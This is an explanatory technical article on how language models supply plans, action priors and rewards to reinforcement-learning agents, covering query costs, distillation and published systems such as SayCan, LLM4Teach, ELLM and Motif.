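# Language models as sources of reward and instruction for reinforcement-learning agents: when to query the model and how to distil its feedback

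## What does a language model add to a reinforcement-learning agent, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The method has produced strong players of board games and video games, but the agent usually starts with no knowledge of the world and can need an enormous number of attempts to discover something obvious. Large language models, which are trained on great quantities of text, contain much of this missing knowledge in a form that other programs can query. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used these models to generate instructions for agents or evaluate what they have done, so that the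 agents learn from this guidance as well as from their own experience.

The word "agent" now has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a language model that acts in the world itself, with the help of a "harness", the code that calls the model in a loop and handles its answers. In most of the research on advice and reward from language models, the agent is a much smaller neural network that picks one of a handful of moves, perhaps thousands of times a second, and the language model is a separate adviser.

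### A key and a locked door

An agent stands in a room laid out as a grid. There is a key somewhere in the room and a locked door in one wall. The agent can turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up an object, or toggle whatever is in front of it, which opens the door if the agent is carrying the key. It sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares, but nothing behind walls or closed doors. It receives a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 for everything else.

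This is a slightly shortened form of the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, in which the agent must also walk through the door to a green square. Door Key belongs to MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds that Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues built to be minimal and easy to modify (*Minigrid & Miniworld*, 2023). Although it is a toy task, *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) still uses a version sixteen squares wide.

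Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the standard vocabulary. At each time step $t$ the agent perceives a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. One step later the environment produces a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's policy, $\pi(s,a)$, is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means finding a policy that makes the discounted return as large as possible on average:

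$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for opening a door counts as 1 if the door opens on the next step and as $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37, if it opens a hundred steps from now. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent succeeds or reaches a time limit.

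The state includes the whole room, but the agent observes only part of it, so a good policy has to depend on what the agent saw earlier, such as a key it walked past. The agent also can't memorise a route, because MiniGrid generates a new configuration for every episode (*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, 2022).

### Why a reward at the door teaches slowly

Researchers call a reward like this one sparse because almost every step earns nothing. This makes learning difficult because the agent learns from differences in reward. In a simple gradient method, each update raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to the gap between the reward it brought and the average reward so far. Before the first success, both numbers are zero, so the gap is zero and the policy does not change.

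Suppose an agent must take exactly ten correct actions in a row to open a door, five to get the key and five to reach and open the door, and it picks at random among five actions. Its chance of getting all ten right is one in $5^{10}$, or about one in 9.8 million. With a small reward for picking up the key, the agent needs about $5^5 = 3{,}125$ attempts to get the key and, once it has learned to do that, about 3,125 more to open the door. This rough calculation exaggerates, since a real agent can make mistakes and still reach the door by one of many routes. But the extra reward still helps because the agent can learn the two halves separately, so the attempts needed for each half are added rather than multiplied.

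*Rank the Episodes* (2021) called two MiniGrid tasks extremely difficult for reinforcement learning alone because of their sparse rewards, and the Farama Foundation's page gives the same warning about Door Key. One old remedy is for the designer to supplement the environment reward, which defines the task, with an intrinsic reward that guides learning. The agent then learns from a sum such as $r^{\text{env}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Curiosity methods, for example, reward novelty. This encourages the agent to explore, but it can receive as much intrinsic reward for visiting a new, empty corner as for finding the key.

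A language model gives the agent a reason to prefer the key. The agent sees a key as three integers that encode the object, its colour and its state, and nothing in those integers connects the key with the door. The language model has learned from text that keys open doors, so it can supply the connection before the agent takes its first step. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, count this head start among the main advantages of combining language models with reinforcement learning.

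A text-only model cannot use the integers directly, so many systems first write a caption, a short text such as "You see a yellow key; the yellow door is locked." A few lines of code can do this in a grid world, but captioning is harder elsewhere. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues warn in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that turning rich sensor data into words loses detail that precise control needs. Models that accept images avoid part of this problem.

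### What to ask for

A language model could help with the locked door in quite different ways, and which one we choose largely determines how often we have to query the model.

A language model could supply a plan: find the key, pick it up, go to the door, open it. Each item is an option, a skill that lasts many steps. Sutton and colleagues define an option as having three parts: a policy, a rule for stopping, and a set of states in which it may start. In their example, a robot may start the option of opening a door only where there is a door, and the option ends when the door is open. They also allow options to time out, which is clearly necessary when searching for a key that is out of sight. Because the options handle differences between layouts, the same plan works in every room of this kind, and a designer can store it after a single query. The plan fails when the task changes, for example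 because someone has put the key in a box. Asking the model for one option at a time handles surprises better but requires a new query whenever an option ends. With either approach, somebody has to write or train the options first.

The model could instead output a single action, such as "turn left", which requires no library of skills. But that action is right only for one position in one room, so storing it helps only when nearly the same situation recurs. Cao and colleagues describe two less binding uses, in which the model narrows the list of actions the agent considers, or the agent treats the model's choices as examples that pull its own policy towards them.

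A language model can also judge what an agent has already done. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Kwon and colleagues as the first to use a large language model for reward design. The study gave GPT-3 a task description, a user's objective and a text version of how the episode ended, asked whether the outcome satisfied the objective, and used the answer as the reward. For the locked door, the question might be whether picking up the key counts as progress. Each stored judgement covers only one observation or episode, but a large enough collection can train a reward model, a small network that judges observations the language model never saw.

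The last possibility is a program that computes rewards. It might add 0.1 the first time the agent holds the key and 1 when the door opens. A program is the easiest option to reuse because it runs at every step without another query, and a person can read it. However, it needs variables that the environment exposes, such as whether the agent holds the key. Pternea and colleagues report that in Text2Reward, a 2023 system that writes reward code for robots, about 90 per cent of the generated code was correct. The common faults were invented attributes, syntax errors and wrong imports. These tend to crash the program at once, which is less of a problem than a program that runs smoothly but rewards the wrong behaviour.

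*MIRA* (2026) describes an agent designed for limited guidance from a language model. The paper lists much the same possibilities and adds critiques in plain language, but these critiques also must be converted into a reward, an action or a plan before an ordinary agent can learn from them.

### What a query costs

Each call to the model costs money and takes time, and the answer may be wrong.

This example uses made-up round numbers to show the scale. The agent takes 30,000 steps a second in a fast simulator, and each answer from the language model takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent. An hour of training without the model is then 108 million steps. The table shows what different query schedules would add to that hour if the queries ran one after another.

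| When the system asks (illustrative) | Queries | Waiting time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 108,000,000 | 1,250 days | $108,000 |
| Once per episode of 300 steps | 360,000 | 100 hours | $360 |
| For a fixed sample of observations | 100,000 | 28 hours | $100 |
| For fifty drafts of a reward program | 50 | 50 seconds | 5 cents |

Sending a hundred queries at once divides the waiting time by a hundred but doesn't change the price, and querying at every step would still take twelve and a half days. The savings in the bottom row are also smaller than they look, because choosing among reward programs can require extra training in the simulator. Eureka, another 2023 system that writes reward code, trains a separate policy for each candidate program to find the best one, as Schoepp and colleagues explain. If each policy needs an hour, fifty drafts take fifty hours of training.

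Cao and colleagues list caching and asynchronous processing among the ways to reduce the delay. Asynchronous processing lets the agent carry on while the model works, but how much that helps depends on the request. An instruction to "turn left" is worthless if it takes a second to arrive, because the agent has by then taken 30,000 steps and finished a hundred episodes. A judgement of a recorded observation is just as good a second later, which gives judgements a considerable practical advantage over instructions during training. A simulator can at least pause and wait for an instruction, but a robot on a staircase can't.

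*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a language model that proposed positions for drones carrying network equipment. The training system used these proposals as part of the reward. Data rates rose by 15 per cent and the number of connected devices by 20 per cent. The tutorial also notes that querying the model during training requires extra computation, and that the whole scheme depends on how well the model reasons about space.

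That dependence is the third drawback, and the hardest to quantify. Schoepp and colleagues report that models used as a source of reward can be overly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, invent things and leave out critical details. They also mention a model that could identify the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors, an equal mix of the three moves, but still favoured rock. The systems in their survey ran largely on models such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so those failures are not a reliable measure of the models of late 2026. Some errors do not depend on the quality of the model, though. If the caption omits that the door is locked, a model could sensibly answer "open the door" and be wrong.

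The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the agent uses it. Schoepp and colleagues point out that even occasional correct advice on actions can cut the time an agent spends exploring, so the advice need not be perfect. This seems right as long as the agent can overrule the advice from its own experience. If the model sends the agent to the wrong corner, the agent loses a few dozen steps and finds no reward there. A wrong reward is more dangerous, because the agent will learn to collect it. In a version of the room where the agent can also put the key down, an agent rewarded for every pickup may keep picking up the key and never reach the door.

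### When to ask, and how to keep the answers

Because of these costs, a designer has to choose when the agent should query the model. When the agent is crossing an empty stretch of floor, the answer will probably be to keep walking, which it would have done anyway. When the key first comes into view, an answer could save thousands of steps. A fixed schedule ignores this difference. A rule that responds to the situation has to estimate, before querying, whether the answer would improve the agent's behaviour. An agent can learn such a rule by reinforcement learning too.

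The other problem is distillation, training a small, fast model to reproduce the answers of a large one. The large model's suggested actions can be used to train the agent's own policy, and its judgements can be used to train a reward model. The small model then runs at the speed of the simulator, and each query remains useful for the rest of training. However, the small model also reproduces the large model's errors and makes some new ones in situations that the queries did not cover. The choice of when to query the large model therefore also affects distillation, because it determines which examples the small model learns from.

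Surveys of the field mostly organise it differently, by the language model's job. Pternea and colleagues reviewed 24 studies from before 2024 and divided them into three groups: those that use reinforcement learning to improve a language model, those that use a language model to help train an agent, and those that combine a trained language model with a trained agent without using either to train the other. Advice and reward for agents belong mainly to the second group, where the model helps with the reward, the goals or the policy. Cao and colleagues list four roles for the model: processing information, designing rewards, making decisions, and generating simulated experience or explanations. Schoepp and colleagues list three: agent, planner and source of reward. These surveys discuss the number of queries chiefly as a computational burden or as a feature of particular planning systems.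 But two systems in the same category can differ a millionfold in how often they call the model, as those in the top and bottom rows of the table do. That difference may matter more than the category to anyone paying for the calls.

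## How can an agent follow a model's instructions and then learn to act without them?

A translator first turns what the agent observes into a caption. The language model, acting as planner, reads the caption and names an option in text, such as "pick up the key". An actor then carries out the option one movement at a time, and the loop starts again with a new caption.

The caption can omit a fact the planner needs, the planner can choose an option that is wrong or impossible at that moment, and the actor can fail to carry out a correct instruction. The early systems are useful examples because their designers measured these failures separately.

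### The chain in a kitchen and in a grid

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave the chain its best-known early form. Their system, SayCan, controlled a robot in an office kitchen, with Google's PaLM as the planner. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model may well propose a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. SayCan therefore does not let the model write freely. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description $\ell$, and the model only scores how likely each description is as the next step for the user's instruction $i$. The system multiplies that score by the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state $s$, and runs the skill with the highest product:

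$$p(\text{success}\mid s,\ell)\times p(\ell\mid i)$$

The success probability comes from reinforcement learning. If a skill earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its expected return from a state is its probability of success from that state. "Pick up the apple" therefore scores low when no apple is in view, even if it sounds like a sensible step.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged the plan correct for 84 per cent and the robot's execution successful for 74 per cent. Choosing skills by the language score alone cut correct plans to 67 per cent. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65 per cent of the errors to the language model, which tended to end long tasks after fetching one of two objects, and the rest to the estimates of success. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the plans were correct for all 21 requests, but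 the robot completed only a third.

SayCan had no dedicated way to tell the planner that a skill had just failed. *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a component called the reporter, which writes a line of text for the planner about what the actor did and what happened. In one of the paper's grid-world tasks, the agent had to examine an object to reveal a hidden property, then pick up one of two other objects depending on that property. Given all the necessary information, a planner with 7 billion parameters chose the right object 58 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while one with 70 billion did so 96 per cent of the time. The actor sometimes failed because an episode ran longer than those in its training, or because the planner phrased an instruction in an unfamiliar way.

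Both planners did worse when a fifth of the reporter's messages were irrelevant, such as "I have moved left", though the larger planner often recovered by repeating its instruction until it received a useful report. Dasgupta and colleagues also trained a reporter from scratch by reinforcement learning. It learned to report truthfully whether an object was near a wall, because accurate reports helped the planner earn the reward.

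Current models would make fewer of these planning mistakes, but even with a better planner, both designs need the language model for as long as the agent operates. They also don't learn from the outcome of the advice, so a planner that sends the agent to the wrong key will probably do it again.

### A teacher for training only

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the chain during training and then throw it away. In their system, LLM4Teach, the language model and its options form a teacher. The agent is a student, a small network that imitates the teacher while also learning from the environment reward. (When2Ask, a system from an overlapping group that learns when to query, still needs the model after training.)

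Training goes in rounds. The student plays a batch of episodes with its own policy. For every recorded state $s$, the translator writes a caption $c(s)$ and the language model chooses among $K$ options. The system does not treat one answer as final. It asks the same question several times and counts how often each option comes up, which gives a probability for each. Every option $k$ has its own policy $\pi_k$, which determines what to do right now, so the teacher's distribution over actions is a weighted mixture:

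$$\pi_T(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\nolimits_{\text{LLM}}(k\mid c(s))\;\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

Suppose the model answers "pick up the red key" seven times out of ten and "explore" three times. If the first option would turn left at this point and the second would step forward, the teacher puts 0.7 on turning left and 0.3 on stepping forward. A designer with access to the model's next-word probabilities can use those instead of asking repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues tried both methods in a room with two usable exits. The two methods worked about equally well, and the student learned faster with either one than with a single hard answer.

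The student then minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, here that of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can shift in one update. $D$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. One choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi_T(a)\ln\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$, which is zero when the two agree. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly the loss penalises disagreement with the teacher in round $i$.

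Because the states come from the student's own episodes, the teacher gives advice about situations the student gets into, including those caused by its mistakes. A recording of a competent player would contain few of these mistaken situations.

The weight starts high, falls linearly until round $i_1$, stays at a small constant until round $i_2$, and then drops to zero. In the grid-world experiments, the agent trained without the teacher after 2,000 rounds.

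### What a wrong teacher does to the student

A small example shows why the weight has to reach zero. There are two actions, worth 1 and 0. The teacher is wrong and puts 0.9 on the worthless one. The student picks the good action with probability $p$. With a cross-entropy penalty, which differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a constant, the student does best by maximising

$$p+\lambda\,\big[\,0.1\ln p+0.9\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

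The derivative is zero where $p^2-(1-\lambda)p-0.1\lambda=0$, so

$$p=\frac{(1-\lambda)+\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+0.4\lambda}}{2}$$

At a weight of 10, the student nearly copies the teacher and picks the good action with probability 0.11. This probability rises to 0.32 at a weight of 1 and 0.91 at a weight of 0.1. These are the best values the loss allows, so more training at the same weight would not help. Even at 0.91, an agent that has to get ten such choices right in a row would succeed in only 39 per cent of its attempts.

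A teacher that favors the right action can also limit the student if it gives other actions some probability. If the teacher gives the good action a probability of 0.9 and the penalty for differing from the teacher has a weight of 1, the student's best probability for that action is 0.95, not 1. The penalty stops distorting the result only when its weight is zero.

Starting the weight at zero would be a mistake, though, because the teacher is the only source of direction until the agent first opens the door. The example also suggests a reason to prefer soft advice. If the teacher puts all its probability on the worthless action, the student's best $p$ is $1-\lambda$ for weights below 1 and zero otherwise. When $p$ is zero, the student never tries the good action, so the environment cannot correct it.

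How quickly the teacher's weight declines also matters, at least in the one task where Zhou and colleagues compared schedules. They tried a constant weight of 0.1 for 2,000 rounds, a linear decline from 10 to 0 over either 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, and a linear decline from 10 to 0.1 over 1,000 rounds followed by a period at 0.1. Only the last schedule worked. They argue that the student's policy oscillates for a while when the teacher's influence is removed, and that a period of light influence helps it through this. Another explanation may be that the student needs enough time in which the reward can outweigh the teacher's mistakes while the teacher still gives some direction. The longer decline to 0 spends only its final 20 rounds below 0.1, whereas the successful schedule spends about a thousand rounds at 0.1. The constant weight gives the student even more time, but without the strong early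 guidance.

### Four rooms and a robot

Zhou and colleagues built four versions of the locked-door room. In the simple one, any key opens the door. Of the others, one has keys of different colours, one has lava on the floor, and one has two exit doors. The planner was ChatGLM-turbo, and the options were exploring, going to an object, picking it up, dropping it and opening a door. In a fifth task, set in the more realistic simulator Habitat, a robot had to drive to a table and pick up an object, with the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna as planner.

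The experiments compared the student with three baselines: the language model choosing options by itself, with no learning; a hierarchical reinforcement-learning agent with the same ready-made options but no language model; and PPO trained from scratch.

| Success rate after training | Language model alone | Hierarchical RL | PPO from scratch | LLM4Teach student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple room | 100% | 96.0% | 10.1% | 96.4% |
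| Lava | 54.6% | 85.1% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| Coloured keys | 46.8% | 95.8% | 6.6% | 94.0% |
| Two exits | 37.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| Habitat robot | 62% | 12% | 0% | 69% |

The student clearly outperformed the model that taught it in three of the four rooms. With a red key, a blue key and a blue door in view, the model could suggest picking up the red key. It also walked into lava, kept exploring after the right key and door were in sight, and tried to pick up a second key while already carrying one. A stronger model would probably guess that the key and door colours should match, but an environment can always have a rule that the prompt leaves out, and the student can learn that rule from the reward.

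The comparison with PPO from scratch makes the method look better than it is, because that agent had no options to work with. Hierarchical RL is a fairer test, and the final results against it are mixed. The student did better with lava, worse with two exits, and about the same in the other two rooms. The main benefit of the language model was speed, since hierarchical RL needed more than 10,000 rounds. In Habitat, the student's lead over hierarchical RL is unlikely to be luck, but its seven-point lead over its own teacher easily could be, as it comes from 100 test runs.

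Once trained, the grid-world student takes far less computation to run than its teacher, since it has about 24,000 parameters and the teacher has 130 billion. But training it requires many queries. With 2,000 rounds of ten episodes, each at least 30 steps long, the teacher must label at least 600,000 states. If each query takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent, labelling them takes about a week and costs $600, and asking every question several times multiplies both figures. Storing the answers should cut the cost a great deal, because the captions list only the objects in view and in hand, so many would be identical. It would help much less in a world with richer captions.

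### Suggestions as a prior

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, treat the model's suggestions as a prior, a starting belief about which actions are sensible that experience then revises. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the return it will get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent chooses with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

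where $\alpha$ plays the part of the weight. This is the exact solution to maximising $Q$ minus $\alpha$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with the two distributions the other way round from LLM4Teach. The reversal makes a real difference. Take the wrong teacher from before, with 0.9 on the worthless action. At a weight of 1 the agent picks the good action with probability 0.23, a little less than the LLM4Teach student. At 0.1 the probability is above 0.999. This version of the penalty charges the agent for actions that the model considers unlikely, but it doesn't charge much for neglecting the model's favourites, so a modest advantage in $Q$ soon wins.

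The drawback is that if the model gives the good action zero probability, the agent will never choose it, however high its $Q$ value. An LLM4Teach student at a weight of 0.1 would still choose it nine times in ten. The practical algorithm has a similar problem because it draws five proposals from the model in each state and uses $Q$ to choose among them, so it can't choose an action missing from those five on that visit.

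Shortening the list of actions is also the source of the benefit. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent can face up to 50 possible actions at once. Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, acting alone, completed 19 per cent of one set of chores. When a learned $Q$ chose among five of the model's proposals, the completion rate rose to 62 per cent. On chores outside the training set, it rose from 4 to 38 per cent.

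Yan and colleagues' main result is about learning from a fixed set of recorded steps. In a cooking game, an ordinary algorithm for this kind of data learned from about 12,000 examples to chop the ingredients for a salad, but not to deliver it. The same algorithm succeeded with about 1,200 examples, 90 per cent fewer, when it was restricted to the model's proposals. This result comes from a single task, and the ordinary algorithm reached a higher return with about 24,000 examples (1.33) than the restricted one did with about 3,900 (1.19). The model's proposals therefore reduced the data needed, but the results don't show that they lead to a better final policy.

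The 90 per cent refers to examples from the game, not queries. Yan and colleagues don't give the total number of queries, but five proposals for each of 1,200 recorded steps would come to only about 6,000. The heavier use of a language model comes after training, because the versions that rely on $Q$ still need one to propose actions, though it can be smaller. Qwen-1.5 with 4 billion parameters completed none of the chores alone, but 35 per cent with a $Q$ trained with the help of a larger model from the same family. Another variant trains a small language model as the policy, with the divergence as a penalty, and needs the proposals only during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, cache the model's suggestions to reduce the number of queries.

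### A surrogate for subgoals

A surrogate is a model that reproduces the language model's answers with less computation. Unlike a cache, which can return only stored answers, it can also supply answers for new situations. *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser, 2025) uses a surrogate in a teacher-student system for tasks with sparse rewards. The language model breaks a task into subgoals, and the surrogate takes over suggesting them.

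A subgoal such as "reach the key" constrains the agent less than an action does, because the agent still has to work out how to get there. It also changes how the number of queries grows with training. If 5,000 answers are enough to build a good surrogate, the number of queries is the same whether the agent then trains for an hour or a month. With LLM4Teach, the number of states to label grows with every round in which the teacher is present.

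An earlier workshop paper on subgoals, *Words as Beacons* (2024), compared three open models, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and DeepSeek Coder, in six environments. The models expressed subgoals as positions relative to the agent, as encoded objects or in plain language. The system rewarded the agent for completing them, and the size of that reward mattered in much the same way as the weight in LLM4Teach. When the reward was too high, the agent relied too heavily on subgoals that were sometimes wrong. A lower reward kept the main task as the agent's priority.

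### Sixty-four episodes of advice

In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) add the model's suggestions to the agent's observations. They criticise methods that force the policy to follow the model or build its suggestions into the reward. Their approach has the advantage that the agent can ignore bad advice. However, the agent may fail to learn what the suggestions mean, and if it does learn to use them, it may go on needing them.

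In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) encountered the second problem in a cyber-defence task. Their agent protects a simulated network of 13 machines by choosing an action, such as isolating or restoring, and a machine to apply it to. In preliminary tests, they used an already trained agent as the teacher and added its recommendation to the student's observations. Over 500 episodes, the recommendation had little influence on the student's choices.

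They had more success when they combined a penalty like the one in LLM4Teach with a mask that lowers the probability of every action except the recommended one while the agent is choosing. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on security text. It was the best of four candidates, although it scored only 45.5 out of 100 on the team's own test questions. Its influence stayed at full strength for 32 episodes, then fell by a quarter of its initial strength every eight episodes, reaching zero by episode 64.

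At first the teacher passed on a single recommended action. After 80 episodes of learning only from this feedback, the student put 99.96 per cent of its probability on one action, whereas an agent trained without a teacher for 10,000 episodes put 55 per cent on its most likely action. Such confidence is hard to undo. In a simple two-action policy, reward shifts the probabilities at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which at 99.96 per cent is about 600 times slower than at an even split. Tholl and colleagues found that improvement stalled until the distribution flattened again.

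They then built a full distribution from the probabilities that the model assigned to each action word and each machine's name. This gave an average reward of about 68 after the guidance ended, compared with 59 with single recommendations. The student also started at about 55, compared with about 25 for an agent learning alone, and reached a good policy roughly 4,500 episodes sooner than the unguided agent, which caught up at around episode 4,800. As in the locked-door rooms, guidance shortened training but did not clearly improve the final policy. The guidance was phased out quickly and evenly, which is closer to the schedules that failed for Zhou and colleagues than to the one that worked, so the best schedule probably depends on the task.

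Each new reply from the language model took about 3.7 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, while the student chose an action in milliseconds. Tholl and colleagues don't report the total number of queries, but it is low because the model advised the student only briefly. If each episode lasted 100 steps, with a new reply at every step, 64 episodes of advice would need 6,400 replies and take about six and a half hours. Querying the model throughout all 10,000 episodes would take 43 days.

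## How does a model's judgement become a reward?

An instruction has to reach the agent in time, and the agent needs the skills to carry it out. Judging what the agent has already done avoids both problems, but the language model's judgement is text, and reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. The simplest conversion is to ask the model whether the agent did what the user wanted and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. In other systems, the model suggests goals, compares two moments of play, or writes the reward as a program. The choice of method determines how many queries training takes and how much information about the environment the model needs.

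### One verdict per episode

Some objectives are easier to recognise than to define. A user may want an agent that bargains stubbornly but be unable to write a formula for stubbornness. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained agents for such users by using GPT-3's judgement of each episode as the reward. The user describes the objective once, by name or with a few labelled examples.

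In the study's most complex task, an agent divides books, hats and balls with a partner, and the user wants the agent to bargain in a particular style. GPT-3's prompt contained three sample negotiations, each labelled yes or no with a short explanation, but not the definition of the style. Its labels matched the definition 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained on those labels showed the right style 80 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for agents trained on the definition. A small network trained on the same three samples got only half of its labels right and needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

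GPT-3's labelling accuracy depended heavily on the explanations. In a simpler game, where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money, one example was enough for GPT-3 if it came with an explanation. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by an average of 32 per cent.

However, labelling accuracy is a poor guide to how well the agent will learn. One bargaining style required the agent never to repeat a proposal, and about 70 per cent of the negotiations broke this rule. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore be right about 70 per cent of the time but teach the agent nothing, since every episode would earn the same reward. The small network answered "no" 96 per cent of the time, and although its labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's, its agents were clearly worse.

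The opposite happened in a set of two-player games with four possible outcomes, where the agent had to find an outcome such as the one with the highest combined payoff. GPT-3's labels were right only 61 per cent of the time, but the agents trained on them succeeded 88 per cent of the time. If two outcomes are correct and GPT-3 misses one, the agent can still learn to choose the other.

This method needs at most one query per episode, and fewer when outcomes repeat. For the money game, Kwon and colleagues labelled 50 proposals in advance and reused the answers over 10,000 steps of training. The judge's input must include whatever the objective depends on. The final split is enough to assess whether the agent got the better deal, but assessing whether it was stubborn requires the whole negotiation.

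For the locked door, a model's verdict at the end of the episode would add nothing, because the environment already signals whether the door opened. Such verdicts are useful where no reward exists, but they do not make a sparse reward denser.

### Rewards for suggested goals

An agent that has not yet completed its task needs rewards along the way. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) bases these rewards on goals that a language model suggests during play. Its system, ELLM, captions what the agent sees and queries the model for sensible things to do next. Near a tree, the model might suggest "chop tree". After the agent acts, ELLM captions what it did and rewards it if the caption is close enough in meaning to a suggested goal.

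A small text encoder, SentenceBERT, measures the closeness. It turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For a caption $c$ and a goal $g$ with vectors $E(c)$ and $E(g)$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\Delta(c,g)=\frac{E(c)\cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g)\rVert}$$

Identical texts have a similarity of 1. If the closest suggested goal has a similarity above a threshold $T$, the agent receives that similarity as its reward, and otherwise it receives nothing. The system also removes any goal the agent has already achieved in the episode, so achieving it again earns no reward.

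Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as placing a table or mining stone. They made exploration harder by giving the agent 260 actions, many absurd, such as drinking a furnace. The agent trained without reward from the game. It unlocked about six achievements per episode with goals from OpenAI's Codex. Agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked about nine.

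About 65 per cent of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. The environment filtered out some of the rest, because the agent can't collect a reward for something it can't do. Five per cent of the suggestions were impossible in Crafter, such as building a house, and produced none of the rewards. Another 14 per cent did not fit the agent's situation and produced 1 per cent of the rewards. But the environment did not filter out pointless actions that the agent could attempt, such as mining grass, which made up 16 per cent of the suggestions and 32 per cent of the rewards.

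The goals Codex failed to suggest did more harm than the silly ones it suggested. For example, it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs for mining stone, so the agent had no reason to make one. Du and colleagues propose filling such gaps by adding a novelty reward or telling the model more about the game.

The trained agent's policy was useful on specific Crafter tasks when it guided a new agent by choosing half of its exploratory actions. Training the original network further on a task worked badly. With the guided approach, ELLM was the only method tested that made some progress on all seven tasks.

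ELLM's main drawback is the number of queries. It requests new goals at every step, so five million steps of Crafter could require five million queries. At the earlier illustrative figures of one second and a tenth of a cent per query, they would take 58 days if run one after another and cost $5,000. Reusing answers for repeated captions would reduce the total.

Du and colleagues used a method that needs fewer queries in Housekeep, where a simulated robot tidies misplaced objects. The system asks the model a yes-or-no question about each pair of object and place, such as whether a lamp belongs on a certain shelf, and stores the answer. Five objects and twenty places would need 100 queries, however long the agent trained. The model recognised 86 and 88 per cent of the correct places in two rooms, but 50 and 67 per cent in the other two, and the agent tidied more successfully in the first pair.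 Some of the supposed errors were matters of taste. For instance, the model would put a vase on the living-room table, but the people who defined the correct places would not.

ELLM also depends on two captions at every step, one of the situation and one of what the agent did. A simulator can supply both exactly. When Du and colleagues trained a network to write the second caption, the system missed 11 per cent of achievements on average. It missed every case of chopping grass, because the people who labelled the training examples had described it as collecting a sapling. It also rewarded some achievements that had not happened, often because two descriptions shared a word such as "wood". Performance fell but remained fairly good.

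*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) combines goals suggested by a language model with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Each query to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 requests five goals. The agent outperformed ELLM in Crafter, so using the goals better can help a good deal, but the method still depends on the language model to suggest them.

### Half a million comparisons

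A judge that can recognise progress doesn't have to name a goal in advance. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), a language model reads two short messages from a game and picks the one that suggests better play. A small network learns from these preferences to assign numerical rewards, and an agent trains on those rewards without further queries to the language model.

The game is NetHack, in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The full game is extremely long and difficult. Between 10 and 20 per cent of its screens come with a message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", which serves as a ready-made caption.

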